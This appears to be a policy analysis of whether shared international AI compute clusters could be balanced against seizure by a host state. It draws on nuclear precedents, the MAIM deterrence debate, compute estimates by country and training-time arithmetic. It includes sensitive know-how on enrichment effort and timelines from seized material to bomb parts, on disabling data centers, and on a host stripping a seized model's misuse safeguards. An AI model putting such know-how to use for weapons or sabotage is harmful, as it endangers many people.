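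Most of the uranium survived. *UN Nuclear Watchdog Believes Iran's Enriched Uranium Survived War With Israel* (Vilches Arguello, 2025) reports that IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the majority was still at Isfahan and Fordow, with some at Natanz. The agency's estimate of 440.9 kilograms, enriched to as much as 60 percent uranium-235, dates from the day the bombing began. The agency can no longer establish the stock's size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The bombing wrecked the plants but caused inspectors to lose track of the material. That is a poor outcome if the attacker fears the material most, as it would after the seizure of an Authority stockpile.

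The strikes also show that the 1946 balance test is incomplete, because two countries with equal plants are not equally secure if one can destroy the other's plant and the other cannot strike back. A host that built its shared site under a mountain would be safe from nearly everyone except the United States. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so their cases are weak evidence of whether anyone would dare to bomb a site that the United States, Russia or China had seized.

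Data centers are easier to disable, as the Iranian drone strikes on three Amazon facilities in March 2026 showed. Brookings notes that an attacker can take a large computing cluster offline by hitting its cooling, transformers or generators, and that data centers are costly to hide. Owners could build underground or use jamming or air defenses, but Brookings doubts that these would reliably stop repeated swarms of cheap drones.

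A cheap attack lowers C in the decision rule. If C falls from 20 to 10, a state that faces a loss of 100 strikes once its suspicion passes 10 percent instead of 20 percent. Retaliation can raise C again. Iran's attack on Amazon was a response to an American military operation, and it hit commercial property in other countries. A state that bombs a seized cluster should therefore expect attacks on its own data centers, including those abroad. If the strike only disables the building, the host may be able to restore the power or move the surviving chips. If the host has already copied the model's weights elsewhere, the strike won't remove those copies.

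### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that the threat of attack could be a source of stability. Their paper, "Superintelligence Strategy", is about national AI projects, which would include a host's effort to build its own AI on a shared cluster it had seized. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expected that if one state was about to be the only one with it, rivals would sabotage that state's project, first through cyberattacks and perhaps eventually through strikes on data centers. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either side could destroy the other even after suffering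 a nuclear attack.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains how the scheme is supposed to keep the peace. States would announce which AI activities they would sabotage, talk regularly about where the limits are, and agree on escalation steps so that nobody begins with missiles. The main red line is "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. States would also accept inspections and avoid hardening their data centers in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Ideally, no state would cross the line, so nobody would have to attack.

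The most damaging criticism is that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its program. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, argue that a state that stops to avoid sabotage loses the program, which is roughly what it would lose through sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the scheme is useful even if a rival keeps going, because the rival may choose less dangerous methods, has to spend money on protecting its sites, and reveals its intentions by refusing to negotiate. That is a reasonable defense of a more modest claim, that the scheme would slow a determined rival rather than stop it.

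This criticism has less force for shared facilities. A host that leaves its site alone keeps a working cluster on its soil and a share of the output, while a host that seizes it may lose both to an attack, so the threat does change the host's choice. The threat is also easier to believe after a seizure, because the other owners would be destroying a site they can no longer use.

The critics also doubt that governments could tell when a rival had crossed the line. Wildeford and Delaney point out that nuclear deterrence depends on an unmistakable event, a missile launch, whereas a state can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. David Abecassis argues that recursion could produce superintelligence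 within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put this at months to years. They also argue that vague red lines can work. They note that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying exactly what would provoke it, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. The power grid is not a very good comparison, because everyone notices a blackout, while automated research may look like a busy data center from outside. The disagreement over speed matters more. If the critics are right about days or weeks, a government would have to attack on suspicion, and in that case the decision rule favors a first strike.

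It is also unclear whether a threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centers is believable. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States' 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. They also think sabotage might fail, since owners can rebuild data centers or move a training run elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja say this judges MAIM by the standards of retaliation, when it is preemption, like the American campaign against Iran's nuclear program. A preemptive attacker only needs to stop the project and does not have to survive a first strike or prove who did what.

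The Iranian example supports the claim that states would be willing to attack, since two governments did attack a program they feared. The results are less encouraging, because the bombing left most of the uranium intact and inspectors without access. The example also doesn't resolve the point about nuclear retaliation.

Other critics think the arrangement would be unstable even if everyone believed in it. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that *Superintelligence Strategy* fails to yield a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no side would want to change on its own, and warns of miscalculation. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) judge that a regime of threatened sabotage is stable only if states can see each other's projects well and disrupt them easily, and they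 rate its risk of war as high. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals out but weak enough to let rival governments in. The drone attacks on Amazon suggest that this balance would be hard to achieve, because a data center left open to a great power's sabotage is also open to anyone with cheap drones.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the critics blame MAIM for dangers created by the race itself. They argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack with or without MAIM, and that talks and inspections would at least reduce the confusion. Schelling's analysis supports inspections, since better warning can reduce mistaken attacks. It gives less support to keeping projects easy to sabotage, because doing so reduces the downside of justified and mistaken strikes equally, and a state would therefore attack on weaker suspicion.

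Two RAND papers propose alternatives that rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes that the United States build defenses against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons and make its own AI industry harder to disrupt, whichever country leads. In the decision rule, resilience reduces the loss from waiting, as balance does, so a state has less reason to strike first. It also avoids putting another site in a rival's territory.

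## Where AI computing power is located

About three-quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so any plan to spread shared clusters among countries would start from a very uneven distribution. No government or international body publishes a count, so that figure comes from outside estimates, mostly by Epoch AI, a research group that uses company statements, building permits, chip sales and satellite images.

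Chips are often in a different country from the company that owns them, and another company may run them. Location matters most for the 1946 balance test because a host state can seize whatever is on its soil. Ownership and operation affect which other governments have legal power over a site and who can withdraw the staff.

### Estimates by country

Epoch AI estimates that, as of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 percent. The estimate comes from the database behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which cautions that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it, because customers elsewhere can rent many of these machines through the cloud. The database covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a website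 that relays Epoch's documentation. The shares are accurate only if the missing clusters are distributed among countries in the same way as the known ones. They probably aren't, because Chinese companies have more reason to conceal chips that the United States restricts.

For October 2025, Abecassis and colleagues, apparently using the same data, count 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7, the group of large rich democracies. These add up to about 1.4 million. But The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that Epoch's separate data on chip sales put the world total above 15 million. The October count includes less than a tenth of that total, and it leaves out every country outside China and the G7, including the Gulf states, Malaysia and India.

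China's share of AI computing power depends heavily on the unit of measurement. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's AI future, puts it at around 5 percent in H100-equivalents and 11.5 percent in gigawatts of electrical capacity. The electrical share is higher because Chinese chips do less computing per watt. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, out of about 20 million worldwide. That would be 14 percent, but it includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which China's government could not seize.

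*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), puts the European Union's share of AI computing power below 5 percent. According to the paper, Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together seem to have less computing power than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic.

Two other estimates of the American share are in circulation, and neither is a good basis for the balance test. *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026), from the investment firm GSFM, gives a figure of 93 percent for July 2026 but no method for calculating it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, by Richardson, Yi and colleagues, uses Synergy Research Group's figure of 54 percent for 2025, which covers the very large data centers of cloud and internet companies, including those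 that store email and run online shops.

| Estimate | Date | US share | China's share | Main blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, known clusters | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | Most clusters are missing |
| Abecassis and colleagues | October 2025 | 78% of those counted | 17% of those counted | Omits most countries |
| Europe 2031 | 2026 | Not given | 5% by computing power, 11.5% by electrical capacity | Relies on estimated chip ownership |
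| ChinaTalk | About 20 million chips worldwide | Not given | 14% | Includes chips rented abroad |
| GSFM | July 2026 | 93% | Not given | No stated method |
| Synergy Research Group | 2025 | 54% | Not given | Includes ordinary computing |

### The largest sites

A country with a large total could still be unable to train a frontier model if its computing power is spread across many small data centers. The size of its largest sites is a rough guide to whether it can. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI ranked SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, first in the world, with 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts of power for its computers. The next four sites are also American: OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (1,019,000), New Carlisle (818,000), Meta's Prometheus (770,000) and Microsoft's site in Atlanta (769,000).

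In November, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI sites for Epoch in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. Because they could not see the chips, they used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on each building's roof, then calculated how much heat the units could remove and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. They excluded a group of nearly identical buildings that had few cooling towers. Blurred fans and a plume of water vapor suggested which of the remaining buildings were running. Assuming that Huawei installs its chips about four months after their sale date, they estimated that the site held about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

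Cottier and Bye estimated that Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2. Based on Epoch's figure from the end of November, the share is 5.5 percent. Even at the top of the confidence interval, it would be about 10 percent.

Horinger may not be China's largest site. Cottier and Bye think two others probably match or slightly exceed it, and an Epoch AI table from June gives Alibaba's site at Zhangbei about 130,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's published method relies on company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, so it can easily miss a site that nobody mentions. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that its directory covered 44 percent of the world's AI compute in September. Only three of the directory's 86 sites were Chinese, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*. A hidden Chinese site as large as Colossus 2 still seems unlikely, because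 it would need roughly two million of Huawei's 910B and 910C chips in the same mix as Horinger's, or a great many smuggled chips. Epoch estimates that Huawei had sold about 1.5 million by the end of March.

### Owners and operators

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. The five companies' share is nearly as large as the share located in the United States, but the two only partly overlap, because the five companies have sites abroad and other companies own many of the chips in the United States.

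A cluster's user may not be its owner. Epoch AI's June table lists the Emirati company G42 as the owner of the Stargate site in Abu Dhabi, which the American company OpenAI uses. Anthropic is the listed user of Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceX. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that organizations other than the leading developers hold much of the world's AI compute. A count of all the chips in a country therefore overstates how much compute it devotes to frontier training, although a government might redirect the rest in an emergency.

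The best evidence on operators comes from Richardson and colleagues' study of 775 data center projects outside the United States. In 2024 the researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each of 193 countries, checked its sources by hand, and searched manually where it found nothing. The projects, some running and some only planned, are in 123 countries and together worth $360 billion. The researchers counted a company as the operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services from it.

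Few projects disclosed how many chips they had, so the study used investment as a stand-in for compute. American companies operate 48 percent of the total by value but only 18 percent of the projects. Among projects with a reported AI use, their shares are 56 percent by value and 27 percent by number. Chinese companies operate 5 percent by value, almost all of it inside China.

Investment is an imperfect measure of computing power. A dollar buys more computing power where construction is cheap or the buyer gets a bulk discount, and a plan announced at $10 billion counts the same as a finished site of that price. The largest gap is that 36 percent of the investment value has no identified operator. Without that part, the American share rises to about 75 percent. The search question asked about "sovereign" projects and partnerships with large companies, which may also have influenced the sample.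 China is probably undercounted, as Richardson and colleagues acknowledge, and the data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf projects.

The study combines its 48 percent figure with Synergy's 54 percent for the United States and concludes that the US government could have some legal claim over 76 percent of the world's computing capacity, or 80 percent for AI data centers. These totals are only a rough guide because they combine a share of capacity with a share of investment. An operator's nationality would not keep soldiers out of a site, but a host that seized an American-run site could lose its operator the same day.

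### The Gulf agreements

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced AI partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a Center for a New American Security report, describes plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and for the UAE to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Saudi partnership consists of agreements between companies, with over $80 billion in investment. If all the Emirati chips were Nvidia B200s or B300s, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, they would add 1.25 million H100-equivalents a year, about 15 times what Horinger has now.

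In its June table, Epoch expected the Stargate site in Abu Dhabi to reach 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 2 million by the start of 2028, which would make it larger than any site running today. The war that led to Iran's strikes on Gulf data centers may delay the project. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the UAE was the fastest place to build, at about 22 months from approval to running chips, but would fall from first to sixth among the ten countries they modeled if a long war delayed projects by a year and raised building and insurance costs. They cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began.

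The agreements were not meant to create strategic balance. Egan supports them but wants safeguards to keep the Gulf states from overtaking the United States in AI compute. Four months before the agreements, the Biden administration had capped exports of computing power to most countries, under a rule that Washington has since withdrawn. Those caps are the closest anyone has come to an international quota on compute, but the United States wrote them alone and intended them to preserve its lead.

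### The balance test with current figures

The balance test counts all the compute on a country's soil, whoever owns it. In the October 2025 count, countries outside the United States had 310,000 H100-equivalents together, and the United States had about 3.5 times as many.

A world total is a better basis than the October sample for comparing computing power inside and outside the United States. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were about a quarter of all AI compute at the end of 2025, so the total was about 20 million. If three-quarters of that was in the United States, the country hosted 15 million and the rest of the world 5 million, a ratio of 3 to 1. The ratio would be 2.3 to 1 if the American share was 70 percent, and 4 to 1 if it was 80 percent.

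| Seizing side and opponents | Seizing side's H100-equivalents | Opponents' H100-equivalents | Growth opponents need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **October 2025 count** | | | |
| US against all others counted | 1,079,000 | 310,000 | 3.5 times |
| US against China, other G7 neutral | 1,079,000 | 231,000 | 4.7 times |
| US and other G7 against China | 1,158,000 | 231,000 | 5 times |
| China against other G7, US neutral | 231,000 | 79,000 | 2.9 times |
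| China against US and other G7 | 231,000 | 1,158,000 | None |
| **World estimate, end of 2025** | | | |
| US against all others | 15 million | 5 million | 3 times |
| US and Europe against China | 16 million | 1 to 2.8 million | 6 to 16 times |
| **Largest single sites, late 2026** | | | |
| Colossus 2 against Horinger | 1,475,000 | 81,000 | 18 times |
| Colossus 2 against Nusajaya, Malaysia | 1,475,000 | 490,000 | 3 times |

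The Nusajaya figure is Epoch's June projection for October, and the site was the largest outside the United States in that table. The other October figures have the flaws already described, but no plausible correction would reverse the result. The United States fails the test against every combination of opponents, and China would fail it only if the United States stayed out.

American capacity therefore already offsets a seizure almost anywhere else, if Washington opposes it. If Malaysia or the UAE seized a shared cluster, its opponents would not need a matching cluster elsewhere to stay ahead in total compute. The states that need geographic balancing are those that fear the United States or doubt it would help them.

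Small shared projects would do little to narrow the gap in computing power between the United States and the rest of the world. Abecassis and colleagues expected five European gigafactories with at least 100,000 AI chips each. With 100,000 B200 chips each, the five would have 1.25 million H100-equivalents, slightly less than Colossus 2 has now. They would raise the rest of the world's total from 5 million at the end of 2025 to 6.25 million, compared with 15 million in the United States. The EU's July call was for seven gigafactories, and two more of the same size would add another 500,000. Forethought's proposal to put half of a joint project in the United States would add the same amount to both sides and leave the gap unchanged.

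### What balance would cost

At the end of 2025, the American total exceeded that of all other countries combined by about 10 million H100-equivalents. Other countries would have needed about 4 million B200 or B300 chips to close the gap. Colossus 2 gets about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from each gigawatt of power supplied to its computers, so at that efficiency the chips would need about 8.5 gigawatts. Cooling and other equipment typically add 20 to 50 percent, which brings the total to between 10 and 13 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

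The cost is harder to estimate. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Epoch puts New Carlisle at $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts, or about $32 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capital cost of that site at $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts, or $38 billion per gigawatt. At those prices the 8.5 gigawatts would cost between $270 billion and $320 billion. New Carlisle runs Amazon's own chips, so sites using Nvidia's could well cost more. For comparison, Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, and companies and governments worldwide to spend almost $1 trillion on data centers.

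But the gap has grown since then. If total compute grew by a factor of 2.2 to 3.3 during 2026 and the American share stayed the same, the gap by December would be 22 million to 33 million H100-equivalents. Closing it would take 9 million to 13 million chips, 19 to 28 gigawatts of power and $600 billion to $900 billion.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data center typically takes 24 months to go from approval to running chips in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. A program starting in December 2026 would therefore deliver little computing power before late 2028, and its German sites would open around the middle of 2030. A year's delay costs about $550 million over the life of a 100-megawatt American data center. At that rate, the extra 18 months in Germany would add about $8 billion to the cost of a 1-gigawatt site.

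Europe 2031 projects that if Europe decided in 2026 to aim for 15 percent of the world's compute by 2031, most of the added capacity would come online in 2030 and 2031. The United States would then have about 60 percent and everyone else, including Europe, 40 percent, so even this program would fail the test against an American seizure. The world total would be about 370 gigawatts by then, and Europe would need about 35 gigawatts more than it is now on course to build, which would cost over $1 trillion at today's prices.

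### Building, moving and capping

Building AI data centers abroad uses chips that could have gone to the United States, because chipmakers are already producing close to their limit. Europe 2031 assumes that each chip shipped to Europe is one that another region does not get. It also assumes that if Europe's share of the world's AI computing power rose by ten percentage points, about nine of them would come out of the American share.

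China also could not fill the gap with its own chips soon. Huawei will produce roughly 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, is scarce. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. For now, any country that wants to balance the United States has to do it mainly with American-designed chips. Richardson and colleagues found such chips in every AI project whose chips they could identify.

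Moving existing chips would be more efficient than building new ones, because each chip moved reduces one side's total and increases the other's. If one side has 15 million H100-equivalents and the other has 5 million, moving 5 million would make them equal, while closing the gap with new chips would take 10 million. Moving chips would also save money, since computing equipment makes up most of a data center's cost. But the chips would need a site to go to. Operators replace chips every three to six years, so chips bought in 2026 for a German site that opens in 2030 might be ready for retirement by then. Five million H100-equivalents is also slightly more than the five largest American sites have today, and their owners seem unlikely to ship them overseas.

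Under a cap, the United States could reach equality without any new buildings by switching off 10 million of its 15 million H100-equivalents, but no American government would plausibly accept a two-thirds cut. It might be more willing to stop adding chips for a while. If all new chips went to other countries, those countries would catch up in four to six months at current growth rates. Building the sites for the chips would take much longer, so most of them would be stored in warehouses in the meantime.

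Compliance with a cap would be easier to check at the factory than at the data center. Almost all leading AI chips come from a single foundry in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so inspectors could count most of them before they are shipped, though they would miss chips made in China. Satellites would help inspectors check the largest sites, but Epoch's directory still leaves out more than half of the world's compute.

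A compromise would divide new chips by quota and leave existing ones where they are. The quota needed depends on how fast the total number of chips grows and when the parties want equal shares. The following table assumes that other countries start with 25 percent of the chips and that no chips are retired.

| Years until equal | Share of new chips other countries need if total compute grows 2.2 times a year | Share they need if it grows 3.3 times a year |
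| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 71% | 61% |
| 2 | 57% | 53% |
| 3 | 53% | 51% |

Within three years, therefore, other countries would need only slightly more than half of the new chips. The existing American lead would hardly matter, because nearly all the chips in use by then would be new. This is more encouraging than the cost figures, but the United States would still have to accept less than half of its own chip designers' output, down from about three-quarters now.

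### Fixed shares in a growing market

Total AI compute has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Europe 2031 estimates that growth has already slowed to around 2.2 times a year and will slow to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the machines that print advanced chips. Part of this slowdown may come from measuring compute in gigawatts, since newer chips do more with each watt. The record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months in computing power but only every ten months in electrical power.

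Either rate would quickly undo a treaty that fixed amounts of compute. If the treaty gave several countries a cluster the size of Colossus 2, each would have about a quarter of the compute of the record cluster 14 months later, if the current trend continued. A treaty that fixed percentages would hold up better, but only if every party kept building in proportion. If the United States and the rest of the world reached equality and new chips then went back to the old three-to-one split, the overall split would be 64 to 36 after one year at the slower rate.

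Countries that build slowly would fall short of their planned share of the world's compute even if everyone followed the rules. The world's compute grows by a factor of 2.2 each year, so it roughly triples in the 18 months longer that a German project takes than an American one. A German site planned to hold 10 percent of the total if built as fast as an American one would open with about 3 percent.

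Forecasts are also a poor basis for quotas. In July 2026, BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) forecast that American data center capacity of all kinds would reach 118 gigawatts by 2030, 52 percent more than BloombergNEF had forecast the previous December. Quotas based on the December figure would have been badly out of date before anyone ratified the treaty.

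If growth slows to 1.25 times a year, shares will drift less, but an imbalance will also be much harder to correct. Starting from a three-to-one deficit, other countries would need almost two years to catch up even if they received every new chip in the world. States that want balance would therefore find it easier to agree on how to divide new chips while production is still growing quickly.

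## Time from seizure to advantage

A count of chips or reactors shows how many a host could hold after a seizure, but not how soon it could use them. The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report assumed that a host would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough bombs to influence a war, which would give opponents time to respond. At an atomic plant, the time from seizure to advantage depends mainly on the material already there, while at a training cluster it depends on what the host does with the chips.

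### From nuclear material to bomb parts

The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb, and it uses these estimates to decide how often to inspect the material. It publishes them in its safeguards glossary, along with the amount of each material it considers enough for one bomb.

| Starting material | Time to finished metal parts | Amount for one bomb |
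| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 8 kg of plutonium, or uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| The same, as oxide or another unirradiated compound | 1 to 3 weeks | Same |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | Same |
| Uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | Uranium containing 75 kg of uranium-235 |

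Seized metal only needs shaping, while compounds need chemical treatment first. Used fuel is so radioactive that workers have to dissolve it behind heavy shielding before they can extract anything. Low-enriched uranium has to go back through an enrichment plant, which is the slowest step.

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment as separative work:

separative work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

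Making one kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 units of separative work, if the waste still contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. Making it from 60 percent enriched uranium takes a little over 2 units, if the waste contains 20 percent. A host that seized a separation plant and a store of 60 percent enriched uranium would therefore have about 1 percent of the work left to do. This is why the consultants' advice to keep stockpiles small and diluted mattered so much. Two hosts with identical plants could reach 90 percent many months apart if only one had a stock of enriched material.

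The IAEA's times assume a thoroughly prepared state that already has every conversion and manufacturing facility it needs, has practiced with substitute materials, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts. They leave out the time to transport the material and assemble the bomb. Iraq was much less prepared in 1990. Its crash program to make a bomb from reactor fuel would have taken about a year, compared with between a week and three months by the IAEA's figures. Inspections every six months, as in Iraq, would be far too infrequent to catch a well-prepared state in time.

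The agency's amounts may also be too high. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, has argued that the thresholds for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large. If it is right, a host state could build a bomb from a stock that inspectors would consider too small for one.

### What the estimates for Iran add

Iran is the best-studied recent case of a state with enriched uranium and no bomb. Before the June 2025 strikes, US intelligence agencies thought it could probably produce enough bomb-grade uranium and build a weapon in three to six months. Afterward they put the time at nine months to a year, according to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026). The American and Israeli attacks that began in February 2026 had not changed that estimate by May, partly because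 they concentrated on conventional military targets. Eric Brewer, who once led US intelligence assessments of the program, thinks Iran still has all of its nuclear material.

Enrichment would be a small part of those three to six months. According to Scientific American's *Iran was nowhere close to a nuclear bomb, experts say* (2026), a fully working Iranian complex could have raised the stock to 90 percent within weeks. Iran would then have had to turn the uranium gas back into metal, shape it into spheres and build explosives around them. The physicist Edwin Lyman thinks Iran might skip further enrichment and make a handful of smaller bombs from the 60 percent material.

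Experts disagree more about the period since the strikes. Arms control specialists James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis think Iran could still build a weapon within a year, while Israel's Atomic Energy Commission says the attacks set Iran back "many years", according to CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*. David Albright, a former UN inspector, argues that Israel's killing of Iranian nuclear scientists has made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. Know-how also matters for a host that seizes an Authority plant. The plant's foreign engineers know how to run it, but unless the host has its own weapon designers, it will take closer to Iraq's one year than the IAEA's ten days.

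An unprepared host would therefore take months to get its first bomb, and a prepared host with a stock of metal might take less than two weeks. The consultants' estimate of a "year or more" was for a larger number of bombs, but opponents who fear even one would have to base their actions on the shorter estimates.

### Running a model already on the site

A host that captured a usable copy of a model and the chips to run it could start using the model almost at once, as long as the owners had not shut the site down. It would first need its own people in control of the building, the network and the administrators' accounts, which might take hours or days.

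Hacking is the use most likely to matter so quickly. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI rated all three models in that family as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and released them with safeguards against misuse. A host that controlled the weights and the software around them could remove many of these safeguards. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August the company moved research on its newer Astra model to more secure environments after finding preliminary evidence that the model might have reached the highest level of cyber risk.

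Opponents could not build anything in response within a few days, so they would have to rely on the models they already have. The United States would hardly be at a disadvantage if a host seized a model that American companies sell to the public. A country without a frontier developer could fall back on open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best of them, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. The gap in hacking ability was larger in October, at six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Both figures compare public models, so they are a poor guide to the lead a host would gain by seizing an unreleased model.

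The model would be less useful as a replacement for skilled workers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed without help in 79 percent of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25 percent of attempts to write the software that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A host that had just lost the site's foreign engineers would want help with that kind of software.

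### Training a new model

Training takes longer, and simple arithmetic gives a rough minimum:

time = training compute / (chips × speed per chip × utilization)

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves after losses from slow networks, memory delays and broken parts. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. At 35 percent utilization, 100,000 H100s do about 3 × 10^24 operations a day, so a run of 5 × 10^26 operations takes about 165 days. A million chips would take about 17 days.

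Developers rarely publish how much compute their newest models took, so the table below also gives times for a run ten times larger. The cluster sizes are current estimates, except for the gigafactory, a planned cluster of 100,000 B200 chips. Each JUPITER chip counts as one H100.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Days for 5 × 10^26 operations | Days for 5 × 10^27 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
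| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 | 690 | 6,900 |
| Horinger, China | 81,000 | 204 | 2,040 |
| EU gigafactory | 250,000 | 66 | 660 |
| Nusajaya, Malaysia | 490,000 | 34 | 340 |
| Colossus 2, United States | 1,475,000 | 11 | 110 |

JUPITER, the most capable jointly procured machine in Europe, would need almost two years for the smaller run and 19 years for the larger one, so it would be practically useless to a German government seeking an AI breakthrough. A gigafactory could do the smaller run in about two months, but the larger one would take nearly two years, by which time the frontier would have moved well beyond it.

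These times assume that the host keeps every chip busy and makes no serious mistakes. Utilization of 15 percent instead of 35 would lengthen the 165 days to 386. The formula also leaves out the work before and after the main run. According to OpenAI, the steps that must all go right include designing improvements, writing evaluations and infrastructure, and catching bugs and unsafe behavior during training, and a failure in any step can delay the others.

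A host that finds a run in progress only has to complete the rest of it. If the owners had finished 80 percent of the 165-day run and left a usable saved copy on the site, the host would need about 33 days, or a little over three days with a million chips.

Equal sites do not protect opponents from a head start in training. If the host and its opponents have clusters of the same size, and both need 165 days, the host finishes first by however many days the opponents took to react. To catch up, they need more chips. Suppose the host's run takes T days and the opponents can put k times as much computing power to work on the same run. They will still finish first if they start within

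T × (1 − 1/k) days

of the host. With twice the chips and a run that takes the host 165 days, they can spend about 82 days deciding what to do. If the host has a million chips and the opponents have two million, they have only eight days. This calls for a stricter standard than the 1946 one, under which opponents needed only as much capacity as the host.

Eight days could be enough for an organization with spare chips, trained staff and working software. When OpenAI restricted its Astra experiments in August, their use of computing power fell by 59 percent in the following week, and other projects took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. But OpenAI was moving its own work between its own machines, while a group of governments would first have to requisition commercial clusters and persuade or order a developer to drop its customers.

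### Using the model to speed up AI research

The largest potential gain would come from using a seized model to improve AI, because each better model could help build the next one. If a host's research runs at *a* times the normal pace and its opponents' at *b* times, then after *t* months the host has gained (*a* − *b*) × *t* months of normal progress on them.

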